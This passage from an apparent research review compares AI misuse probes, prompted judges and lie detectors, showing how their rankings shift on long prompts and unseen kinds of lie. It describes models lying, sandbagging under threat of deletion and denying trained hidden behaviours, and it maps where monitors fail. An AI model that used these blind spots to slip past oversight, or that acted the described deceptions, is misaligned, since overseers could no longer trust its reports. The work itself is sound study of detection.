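| AlphaEvolve, early version | 0.2 | 9.28 | 4.74 (4) | 1.11 | 7.79 | 4.45 (7) |
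| AlphaEvolve, final version | 0.1 | 9.74 | 4.92 (5) | 1.72 | 4.76 | 3.24 (4) |
| Attention, run with MultiMax | 1.88 | 8.35 | 5.12 (6) | 43.97 | 0.0 | 21.99 (9) |
| Attention | 0.3 | 9.98 | 5.14 (7) | 0.0 | 87.88 | 43.94 (11) |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12 | 9.51 | 5.32 (8) | 82.14 | 0.0 | 41.07 (10) |
| Rolling window, 20 heads | 0.5 | 11.37 | 5.94 (9) | 1.0 | 5.19 | 3.10 (3) |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01 | 11.37 | 6.19 (10) | 13.55 | 1.73 | 7.64 (8) |
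| Linear, mean-pooled | 1.05 | 13.69 | 7.37 (11) | 0.5 | 99.13 | 49.82 (12) |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 15.31 | 7.81 (12) | 7.76 | 0.4 | 4.08 (6) |

The squared rank differences sum to 126, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 126}{12 \times 143} \approx 0.56$$

Of the 66 pairs of probes, 19 change order between short and long inputs. The same probe ranks first on both, so a team that compared all twelve on short prompts would also have chosen the best one for long inputs. A team choosing only between plain attention and plain MultiMax would have chosen wrongly, because attention has the lower average error on short inputs (5.14% against 7.81%), but on long inputs its error is more than ten times as high.

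Of the twelve probes, the two AlphaEvolve designs were not entirely new to long inputs. Their final training data contained no long prompts, but the search that produced them used some long-context data to score candidates.

An appendix to the paper comes closer to comparing a general benchmark with a safety-relevant test. Kramár and colleagues used Gemma 2, a smaller open model from Google, to train the same designs on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics, and tested them on data from the same source. The attention probe had the highest median AUROC in the table of results, at 0.9834, just ahead of the AlphaEvolve designs at 0.9833 and 0.9830. (The accompanying text gives 0.975 for both kinds.) The rolling-window probe run with MultiMax, which leads on long cyber prompts, reached 0.9760 and came eighth of the ten designs that appear in both experiments. Across those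 ten, the rank correlation between the public datasets and the long cyber inputs is about −0.2. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, since the two experiments differ in model and metric and the top nine designs on the public data lie within 0.014 of one another, but it does show that a near-perfect score on ordinary data is a poor guide to performance on long prompts.

The rolling-window design also did badly in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), which retested it on requests related to biological weapons. The metric, log-space AUROC, covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, and guessing would score about 2 out of 100. With Llama 3.1 as the monitored model, the probe scored 93.41 when the harmless examples were random chats, but 19.58 when they were conversations about biology. In the biology test, a probe that averages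 over the whole text and gives high-scoring tokens more weight scored 53.53. The paper promotes a rival design, which scored 68.29, but the rolling-window probe's drop is too large to be explained by bias toward that design.

### What a single threshold hides

Three probes in the table caught every long attack, but one of them, MultiMax with 20 heads, also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. Ranking the probes by missed attacks alone would still tie it for first, because that ranking ignores false positives.

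The attention probe may still be able to tell long attacks from harmless long prompts, even when it fails to flag them. In the invented example, the long attack scored −0.63, while a harmless prompt of the same length would score −1. The probe misses the attack with its threshold at 0, but a threshold of −0.8 would separate the two. A set of such prompts would have a false negative rate of 100% at the original threshold and an AUROC of 1. The real probe flagged no harmless long prompts, so there was room to lower its threshold for long inputs. The published error rates aren't enough to determine how much that would have helped, but a team could find out with some labelled long prompts and no retraining.

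Which probe wins also depends on how errors are weighted. If the averages in the table use the paper's weights of 50 for a false alarm and 5 for a miss, rho rises slightly to about 0.62, but the same probe no longer wins on both short and long inputs. An AlphaEvolve probe comes first on short inputs, while the 20-head rolling-window probe, seventh on short inputs, comes first on long ones.

Kramár and colleagues also report results from an earlier weighting that gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, which led to higher thresholds. Repeating the equal-weight calculation on these figures gives a rho of only 0.24. The rolling-window probe run with MultiMax is still the best on long inputs but comes eighth on short ones, where plain MultiMax now leads narrowly. In the paper's own ranking under these weights, the plain attention probe is joint third of 15 classifiers, with a total error of 0.94%,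 even though it misses 92.21% of long attacks.

Whether probes beat prompted judges depends on the weight given to misses. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, prompted to classify the requests, have total errors of 2.04% and 2.21%, both lower than any probe's. With a weight of 1, two rolling-window probes have the lowest total errors, 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

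### How firm the differences are

A probe's performance depends partly on its random starting weights, so the team trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error. To compare two designs, it repeatedly resampled each design's 100 runs, picked the run with the lowest validation error from each sample, and counted how often one design's pick had the lower test error.

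The rolling-window probe beat both linear probes in every resample, plain attention in more than 99.6% of resamples and plain MultiMax in more than 99.9%. It beat the final AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time and its own MultiMax version 48% of the time, so the study found no clear winner among these three. The MultiMax version had a slightly lower test error but varied much more between runs, so the team used the ordinary rolling-window probe for further experiments.

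This procedure treats the test prompts as fixed, so it doesn't show how the probes would compare on a new sample. The test set had at most 918 short attacks, so a miss rate near 9% has a standard error of at least 0.9 percentage points. This adds an error of about half a point to the averages above, where the top five probes on short inputs are within 0.61 points of one another. Some of the noise cancels because every probe was tested on the same prompts, but the order of those five is still uncertain. The attention probe's failure on long attacks is far larger than this error.

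Choosing among runs of one design raises the same difficulty as choosing among designs. For one of the less stable designs, the median run had a test error of 7.6%. Picking the run that did best on the short validation prompts lowered the error to 4.5%, still about twice the best run's 2.2%.

### Training on long inputs

The team also trained an attention probe on data that included long prompts. Its miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, with false alarms on 1.17% of harmless long prompts, while its miss rate on short attacks barely changed (9.98% to 9.40%). Its average error on long inputs, about 1.3%, is lower than any probe's in the table. The change in training data moved the same architecture from eleventh place to first, so a ranking of architectures holds only for the data they were trained on.

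Training took 22 times as many resources, largely because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The final AlphaEvolve probe didn't need those extra resources, and its total error was nearly as low, at 2.53% compared with 2.38%.

Long training data did not help attention pooling as much in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained six kinds of probe on records of AI agents at work, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens, and tested how well the probes identified the harmful parts of a record. Their metric was an AUROC limited to false positive rates below 10% and rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. Attention pooling scored lowest, at 0.786, while the best probe, which updates a small memory at each token, scored 0.884. On isolated requests, attention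 pooling scored highest of the three probes tested, but its lead was within the sampling error (0.873, against 0.867 and 0.866).

The different task may explain the result. An attention probe's running average includes earlier harmful passages, so harmless text that follows them can still score high. The attention probe falsely flagged 16.73% of harmless passages, compared with 10.83% for the memory probe, which fits this explanation. When the task was only to detect whether a record contained any harm, attention pooling was still last, but the gap was smaller, at 0.930 against 0.950.

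Alfano and colleagues also compared their memory probe with three prompted judges. The judges scored slightly higher than the probe on isolated requests (0.877 to 0.893, against 0.867) but much lower at locating harm in long records (0.756 to 0.781, against 0.884). Length is only one possible reason the ranking reversed. The probe was trained on records like those in the long test, labelled by the same process, whereas the isolated requests were unlike its training data.

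### Cascades

A team doesn't have to choose between a probe and a prompted judge. In a cascade, the probe scores every prompt and passes only the uncertain ones to the judge. With probe score $s$ and two thresholds:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the judge's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

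According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades of this kind. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that uses activation probes first and then a model-based reviewer.

Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by starting with the judge handling every prompt, then moving prompts to the probe from the two ends of its score range. At each step, they pick the end that adds the least error per judge call saved. The error can even fall, because the probe is sometimes right where the judge is wrong. The best combination of the rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than either alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The paper reports that 8% of prompts went to Flash in one place and 3% in another. The error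 bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade does not correct a probe's confident errors. If a long attack scores below $\tau_1$, as dilution makes likely with plain attention, it is never sent to the judge. The first-stage probe therefore has to give middling scores to the prompts it would otherwise get wrong, and a team can check this only on prompts like those it expects in use. The judge also has to be tested on such prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones, while the cheaper Flash Lite missed 11.37% and 55.41%.

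## Lie detectors tested on lies of a different kind

The long prompts in the Gemini study contained the same sort of attack as the short ones. Lie detectors face a bigger change, because a model could mislead people for many reasons and in many ways, and builders can collect examples of only some of them. Researchers therefore train or tune detectors on some kinds of lie and test them on others. All of these tests involve lying, so the comparisons are between safety-relevant tests. The test closest to a general benchmark is a set of trivia questions that models are told to answer wrongly.

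Most of these studies define a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. Honest mistakes don't count, so labelling a statement a lie requires some evidence of what the model believes.

### Collecting lies in twelve settings

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of language models. They first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded the answer as its belief. They then asked again in a setting that gave the model some reason to answer differently. A conflicting answer became a candidate lie, and they checked whether the model stuck to it when challenged. The 12 settings cover several kinds of lie, including:

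- Factual lies. Playing a family's press representative, a model denies a criminal conviction that it knows about.
- Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The prompt tells a model that it will be deleted if its chess rating passes a limit. The model picks the worse of two moves and defends the choice.
- Unfaithful reasoning. Worked examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star.
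- Sycophancy. The model gives up a stated belief to agree with the user.
- Role-play. As a drug company's spokesperson, the model blames a recall on packaging when the real concern was contamination.

The labels are not very reliable. GPT-5 reviewed them with access to all the background information and changed about a quarter. When one of the researchers labelled small samples by hand, GPT-5 agreed with her on all ten cases of sycophancy but on only six of ten cases in the game-based settings.

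### Fine-tuned detectors and prompted ones

The detectors were models from Google's Gemma 3 family. Each received a transcript ending in a question such as "Did you lie?" and had to answer A for yes or B for no. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned them on several thousand examples, half of them lies, drawn from half of the lie types. They then tested the detectors on both the lie types used in training and the remaining ones.

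Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training. On other lie types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely higher than a Gemma model achieved with a prompt alone. Larger prompted models often did better.

A team that tested only on familiar lies would see 0.95 against 0.60 and pick fine-tuning. Suppose it also had a larger model that scored a hypothetical 0.85 on every kind of lie with a prompt alone. The fine-tuned detector would score 0.10 higher than that model on familiar lies but at least 0.10 lower on new ones. The ranking would reverse in this way for any prompted model scoring between about 0.75 and 0.95. The strongest prompted model in the study, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99, which would beat the fine-tuned detector on both familiar and new lies. However, it was apparently tested on its own lies, so its score isn't directly comparable with Gemma's, and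 a model of that size costs far more to run.

A prompted model's score also depends on how the question is worded. The AUROC of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 across different questions and lie types. Models of every size did better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?"

Adding more types of lies to the training data did not improve detection of unseen types. On familiar types, most of the gain came within the first 50 training steps, or about 400 examples. Detectors transferred mainly between similar settings. One trained on a particular false claim of inability also caught chess sandbagging, which involves a similar claim, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

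Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In the star example, the part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's effect on the answer. Training the model to report this lie would then require it to report something it cannot detect. This explanation fits the better results of third-person questions, which require no introspection.

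The other two explanations cast doubt on the labels. Some supposed lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model changes its answer because the question has changed. In one variant of sycophancy, where a model judges a statement differently when told that it wrote the statement, GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels. Role-play may also temporarily change what the model believes, in which case the detector learns to recognise a change of context. If either explanation is right, the poor transfer is partly due to a faulty test as well as faulty detectors. The study did not examine the models' internals, so it does not show how much each explanation contributes.

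### Four designs of detector

Hopkins and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model as a judge. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared a wider range of tools. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and they ran four detectors:

- The reasoning judge is a prompted judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's answer and the reasoning written before it. It doesn't see the system prompt, which may contain an instruction to lie. It rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm.
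- The Apollo probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. Its training data pair the opening of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the", with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The statement breaks off before it becomes true or false, so the probe has to pick up the effect of the instruction on the activations. In use, it averages its scores over all the tokens of an answer.
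- The Did-You-Lie probe, which Cooney and colleagues introduced, works on a follow-up question. After the model has answered, the evaluator asks it whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no". Its training examples ask which country a city is in. The model answers honestly, lies and then confesses, or lies and then denies it, so the probe can't simply rely on the model's yes or no.
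- The unrelated-questions classifier, from Pacchiardi and colleagues, asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. It needs no activations, only the probabilities of the two possible replies.

For question $q_i$, the last of these detectors computes

$$z_i = \log p(\text{yes} \mid q_i) - \log p(\text{no} \mid q_i)$$

and a logistic classifier combines the 50 values into one score. The idea is that a model that has just lied answers even irrelevant questions a little differently.

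The test with prompted lies uses trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answers under either one of 64 system prompts that give it a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role or a direct order, or one of 64 that encourage honesty. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to maintain the lie if challenged, which makes the test harder for detectors that use follow-up questions.

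To study trained lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to show a bad behaviour for testing detection methods. They combined seven hidden behaviours with two Qwen models of 27 billion parameters, and dropped one of the 14 combinations because it didn't lie consistently. One organism assumes that the user is female and denies doing so when asked. Another invents academic citations, and a third deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it, recorded the model's responses under that prompt, and trained the model to respond the same way without it.

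The three detectors other than the judge had their own training data for each model, including each organism. But the researchers used a separate set of prompted trivia lies to choose details such as the layer and the type of classifier. This procedure resembles a team tuning its tools on plentiful examples and hoping they will work on the rarer failure.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

The main metric is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to lies and honest answers:

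$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate}}{2}$$

Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows median scores for prompted and trained lies, except for the judge's first entry, which shows its scores on the two Qwen base models. The middle column comes from an extra test on one base model, which received the system prompt about the user's gender instead of being trained on the behaviour.

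| Detector | Prompted trivia lies | Prompted denial of the user's gender | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The judge ranks first in every comparison, but the test favours it. To make sure that the model organisms held the beliefs they denied (whether such models really lie is disputed), the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. The system prompt also told the model to reason explicitly about the user's gender before denying that it knew. A judge that reads the reasoning can therefore find the answer stated there. The study did not include a model that also concealed its purpose in its reasoning, which would be a harder case.

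The judge's lead also depends on being able to read the model's reasoning. Cooney and colleagues tested 32 open models on prompted trivia lies, and the judge is first or tied for first on 28 of them. It comes last on the other four, Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes out its reasoning before answering. On Llama, the judge scores 0.53, while the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions both reach 0.84.

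A team that couldn't rely on readable reasoning would choose among the other three detectors. Based on the median scores for prompted lies, it would slightly prefer the Apollo probe or the unrelated questions to the Did-You-Lie probe. But both fall almost to chance on trained lies, where the Did-You-Lie probe still scores 0.65. This change in ranking is less certain than it looks. In the separate prompted-lie results for the two Qwen base models, the Did-You-Lie probe scores 0.88 and 0.93, about level with the Apollo probe at 0.84 and 0.95, and the unrelated questions score lowest at 0.80 and 0.76. A team using those results would already have had reason to reject the unrelated questions, but not to prefer one probe to the other.

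The middle column provides firmer evidence. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions fail on denials of the user's gender even though no training is involved, so the kind of lie alone is enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe works on the prompted denials but is much less accurate on the trained ones, which suggests that training disrupted the signal it uses.

Part of the gap between the two probes comes from their thresholds. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. As with the probes for Gemini, a detector can rank answers well but perform poorly because its threshold is badly placed. On trained lies, both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked answers about equally well, compared with 0.62 for the unrelated questions. On prompted lies, the unrelated questions had the highest AUROC at 0.93, followed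 by the Apollo probe at 0.91 and the Did-You-Lie probe at 0.87.

The original work on the Apollo probe also had a threshold error. Its released code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the method as described averaged scores over whole answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of role-play lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

### The order across Liars' Bench

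Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks, 2025) was built to test lie detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, divided into seven datasets. According to the summary in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a prompted judge was the strongest detector overall but could not detect the lies in one dataset, in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. The words "I do not know the answer" are the same whether the claim is true or false, so a judge cannot tell them apart by the wording. The only one of the benchmark's probes that caught these lies had been trained on the benchmark's own examples.

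The other probes were weak on most of the datasets. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. The judge ranked first overall, which would have been a good guide for most of the benchmark but would not have helped a team worried about models hiding dangerous knowledge.

Al Zami and colleagues tested further detectors on the same data. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. The first two columns give results for the same kind of probe, trained on the same pairs of instructions but reading different layers. The persona detector measures how far the activations point in the direction that leads from the model's activations when playing honest characters to its activations when playing deceptive ones. The knowledge detector compares questions the model can answer with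 questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial of knowledge.

| Dataset | Probe, layer 20 | Probe, layer 40 | Persona | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of something false about the model | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
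| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Lying on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Each of the four detectors ranks first on at least one dataset. The two probes differ only in the layer they read, and a test on instructed lies would show little difference between them. But on denied knowledge, the layer-20 probe scores 0.12 and the layer-40 probe scores 0.94, while on insider trading the layer-20 probe scores 0.93 and the layer-40 probe scores 0.34.

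The persona detector has the best average, partly because the researchers designed its extra characters after seeing earlier detectors fail on denied knowledge. They designed the knowledge detector after seeing the same failures. The high scores on the denied-knowledge dataset also need to be compared with a simple baseline, like the token count in the hallucination study. Nearly all the lies in the dataset are denials of knowledge, while most honest answers are not, so a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.92.

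Al Zami and colleagues removed this clue by looking only at replies with exactly the same wording, 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The layer-40 probe fell to 0.78, the persona detector to 0.72 and the knowledge detector to 0.79. The usual range for randomly chosen directions in the activations extended to 0.73, so the persona detector's score could be due to chance. The knowledge detector had a real but modest signal, although the lies and the honest denials still answered different questions.

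Despite a good AUROC, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies about denied knowledge at the benchmark's threshold. The ranking of detectors also varies between models. The persona detector clearly beats the layer-20 probe on Llama, Mistral and Gemma but loses to it on Qwen, where the persona detector averages 0.44 and the probe 0.53.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found similar changes with other probes on a Mistral model. They trained on a separate collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested on four of the benchmark's datasets. A fifth of the way through the model's layers, logistic regression was the best of six methods on the persuasion lies, at 0.76, and a probe on a follow-up question was the worst, at 0.54. On denied knowledge, logistic regression scored 0.14 and the follow-up probe came first with 0.42, which is worse than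 guessing and so has no practical value. Two thirds of the way through the layers, the follow-up probe fell to last place on that dataset, with 0.12. The researchers did not test whether the smaller differences were statistically significant.

### Choosing the prompt that trains a probe

The Apollo probe learns from a pair of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, and its performance depends heavily on their wording. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 versions of the probe on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three factors accounted for more than 3%.

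This result need not contradict the large effect of the layer in the Llama results above, because a factor that matters little on the datasets used for tuning can matter a lot on others. The researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, and scored the probes on three datasets that included neither insider trading nor denied knowledge.

They then wrote 16 pairs of instructions, each aimed at one kind of deception, such as bluffing, evasion or concealment, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets. The best pair differed between datasets:

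| Test | Original instructions | Best of the 16 | Kind of deception in the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion lies from Liars' Bench | 0.984 | 0.985 | Not stated |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | Concealment |
| Known facts denied under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 | Dishonesty under pressure |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 | Varies |

When the researchers chose a single probe by its average score on validation data, the average rose only to 0.721. The 0.797 in the table is optimistic because they picked the best of 16 probes for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset, and one of 16 will often do well by luck.

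To measure how much the rankings depended on chance, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random and ranked the probes on both halves. The average rank correlation (Spearman's rho) was 0.69, and the top probe on one half was also the top probe on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The correlation ranged from 0.99 on instructed lies to 0.20 on a dataset where all the probes were weak. Because rankings differ even between halves of the same dataset, some of the disagreement between different datasets is bound to be noise.

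Knowing the kind of deception in advance helped somewhat. On artificial test sets built around one kind each, the probe trained on that kind beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. A team that wants to detect concealment would do well to include a probe trained on concealment among its candidates, but would still have to test that probe against the others.

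### When a probe's scores invert

With the right model and data, the Apollo probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as sandbagging and insider trading in its original evaluation, as Natarajan and colleagues recount. In a rerun on five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on the original study's role-play conversations averaged about 0.9 on held-out conversations of the same kind. On sandbagging, they scored between 0.157 and 0.273, which is worse than chance and means they usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

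Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.157 into 0.843, but a team would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that it should do this. The test was also unusual in that a model with 70 billion parameters wrote all the text and the smaller models only processed it, so the lies were not their own. The probe could also have been responding to format, because the role-play data consist of free conversation and the sandbagging data consist of multiple-choice answers.

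A follow-up on one of the small models, Llama 3.2 3B, compared probes that average over different tokens. Each probe was trained on role-play using the same averaging rule as in the test. The follow-up tested the probes on 912 sandbagging responses in two forms, the original text and a standard sentence that gives only the chosen answer.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Standard sentence |
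|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Averaging only the last four tokens removes the inversion on the original responses, but the score is still poor at 0.577. On the standard sentences, the whole-response probe does slightly better, so which method scores higher depends on the format of the answer. The standard sentences also leave out the reasoning behind the labels, and it's doubtful whether they still express any deception. The experiment shows that the score is sensitive to format and averaging, but it doesn't identify the cause of the inversion.

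The inversion does not always occur, even within a single model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a role-play probe on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B that scored 0.606 on sandbagging. The same model had given the lowest of the five scores, 0.157, when the probe read an earlier layer and processed the activations differently.

Yoo and Skapars also investigated why such probes transfer badly. They broke down the role-play activations into principal components and kept the 100 that account for most of the variation. A probe trained directly on sandbagging examples in this reduced space reached an AUROC of 0.869, so the components contained the information needed to detect sandbagging, but the role-play probe gave weight to the wrong ones. Using labelled sandbagging examples to select about 14 components, while still fitting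 the weights on role-play alone, raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.832.

In a test without those labels, a language model described each component and rated how well it would apply to other kinds of deception. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.662, which was about a quarter of the improvement over the ordinary probe that came from selecting components with labels. The rest of the improvement required labelled examples of sandbagging, which a team preparing for an unseen kind of lie would not have.

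## A lie-detection competition with two validation sets

In July 2026, 19 teams entered *Aletheia's Quest*, a competition to build the best lie detector for language models. Cadenza Labs, where members had helped write Liars' Bench, ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University service that lets researchers study the internals of large models remotely. Public leaderboards showed each team's scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, while hidden test sets were to decide the final places. All of these sets contain lies, so this is again a comparison between safety-relevant tests.

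### Rules and tracks

Like Liars' Bench, the contest defined a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. The suspect models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some had extra training that changed how they lied, including a version of Gemma that insisted Somalia was a type of pasta.

Each detector returned a score and a yes-or-no verdict for every transcript. It had 30 minutes to process a set of 400 transcripts and no internet access. Detectors in the black-box track could read the conversation, question the suspect model further and consult a small judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Detectors in the white-box track could also use the suspect model's activations and token probabilities.

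The teams did not know what Iris and Notus contained. The organisers shared separate development data, which consisted mostly of short factual lies. They had recruited other researchers to build the hidden sets and asked for new kinds of lie that current detectors would find difficult, in a call for proposals titled *Red Team* (Cadenza Labs), so they intended the hidden data to differ from the public data.

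### Six baselines on Iris and Notus

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that led both leaderboards for most of the month, published scores for six of the organisers' baseline detectors. Three use only text or answer probabilities: a prompted judge, a self-assessment by the suspect model, and the unrelated-questions method introduced in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The other three are probes. One averages over the answer, one reads a follow-up question about deception, and the third is the Did-You-Lie probe from Cooney and colleagues.

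The table averages each baseline's results over the three model families, with ranks in brackets.

| Baseline | AUROC, Iris | AUROC, Notus | Balanced accuracy, Iris | Balanced accuracy, Notus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.961 (1) | 0.556 (2) | 0.821 (1) | 0.541 (1) |
| Probe on the answer | 0.746 (2) | 0.543 (4) | 0.565 (3) | 0.511 (3) |
| Follow-up probe | 0.740 (3) | 0.523 (6) | 0.608 (2) | 0.503 (4) |
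| Unrelated questions | 0.587 (4) | 0.548 (3) | 0.500 (6) | 0.523 (2) |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.561 (5) | 0.569 (1) | 0.503 (4) | 0.501 (5) |
| Self-assessment | 0.503 (6) | 0.524 (5) | 0.502 (5) | 0.498 (6) |

The Did-You-Lie probe ranks fifth by AUROC on Iris and first on Notus, and Spearman's rho between the rankings on the two sets is only 0.09. Chance could have produced much of this reordering, because the Notus scores are all close to 0.5 and to one another.

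### How much of the new order is noise

An AUROC for $m$ lies and $n$ honest answers is based on $mn$ pairs of one lie and one honest answer. The pairs are not independent, because each lie appears in $n$ of them and each honest answer in $m$.

Suppose a detector's scores carry no information and there are no ties. Each pair then comes out right with probability 1/2, which gives it a variance of 1/4. Two pairs that share a lie both come out right if that lie has the highest of three scores, which happens with probability 1/3. Independent pairs would both come out right with probability 1/4, so the covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The same holds for two pairs that share an honest answer. Each pair shares its lie with $n-1$ others and its honest answer with $m-1$ others, so the variance of the AUROC is

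$$\frac{1}{mn}\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{n-1}{12} + \frac{m-1}{12}\right) = \frac{m+n+1}{12mn}$$

EleutherAI says each set has 400 rows but doesn't give the share of lies. The published balanced accuracies are all multiples of 1/400, allowing for rounding, which is consistent with 200 lies and 200 honest answers. With that split, the variance is 401/480,000 and the standard error is 0.029. Averaging over three models reduces the standard error to 0.017.

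The best and worst of six equally good detectors would differ by about 0.042 by chance. The best and worst of the six baselines on Notus differ by 0.046. The Did-You-Lie probe leads the judge by 0.013, about half the standard error of that difference. The true noise may be somewhat smaller, because the detectors scored the same transcripts. The order of the averages on Notus is therefore very weak evidence about which baseline is best.

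The averages across models mostly hide a real reordering of the baselines on Gemma. On that model, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.338 on Iris, more than five standard errors below chance, and 0.705 on Notus, seven standard errors above it. It moved from last of the six baselines to first, with a lead of 0.122 over the next one on Notus. Its Notus average looks ordinary because it scored about 0.50 there on the other two models.

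The judge's drop from 0.961 to 0.556 is also far too large to be noise. It still had some signal on Notus, mainly on Nemotron, where it scored 0.611.

### Scores near the ceiling

Iris had the opposite problem. A baseline score of 0.961 leaves only 0.039 for every better method to share.

EleutherAI's black-box detector had a much larger lead over the baseline judge on one validation set than on the other. The detector first hides the suspect's final reply and has the small judge answer the question itself. The judge then rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out the persona and padding. Finally, the judge classifies the reply as honest or deceptive twice, with the order of the two options swapped to cancel any bias toward one position. This procedure averaged 0.885 on Notus, 0.33 above the baseline judge, and 0.966 on Iris, 0.005 above it.

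The standard error is smaller when the AUROC is close to 1. A common approximation gives about 0.009 for a single AUROC of 0.97, or 0.005 for an average over three models. Even so, the lead on Iris is within the noise, so a team that tested only on Iris would have had no good reason to prefer the more elaborate method.

The same compression affected the top of the leaderboard. EleutherAI finished with average AUROCs of 0.926 in the black-box track and 0.945 in the white-box track. On the last day another team, SAIN, overtook it in both, with about 0.95 and 0.97. EleutherAI's white-box entry already averaged 0.987 on Iris, so a perfect score there would have raised its overall average by less than 0.01. Most of SAIN's white-box lead must therefore have come from Notus.

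Success on that set may also depend on the kind of lies it contains. EleutherAI suspects that most of the competition's lies concerned general knowledge, which a judge can check for itself. Its researchers selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. They paired every question with the same scripted reply, in which the model says it doesn't know. The reply is false for the first group and true for the second. Three judges reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, even though the replies were identical. Using only whether the small Qwen judge could answer the question gave a higher AUROC, about 0.82.

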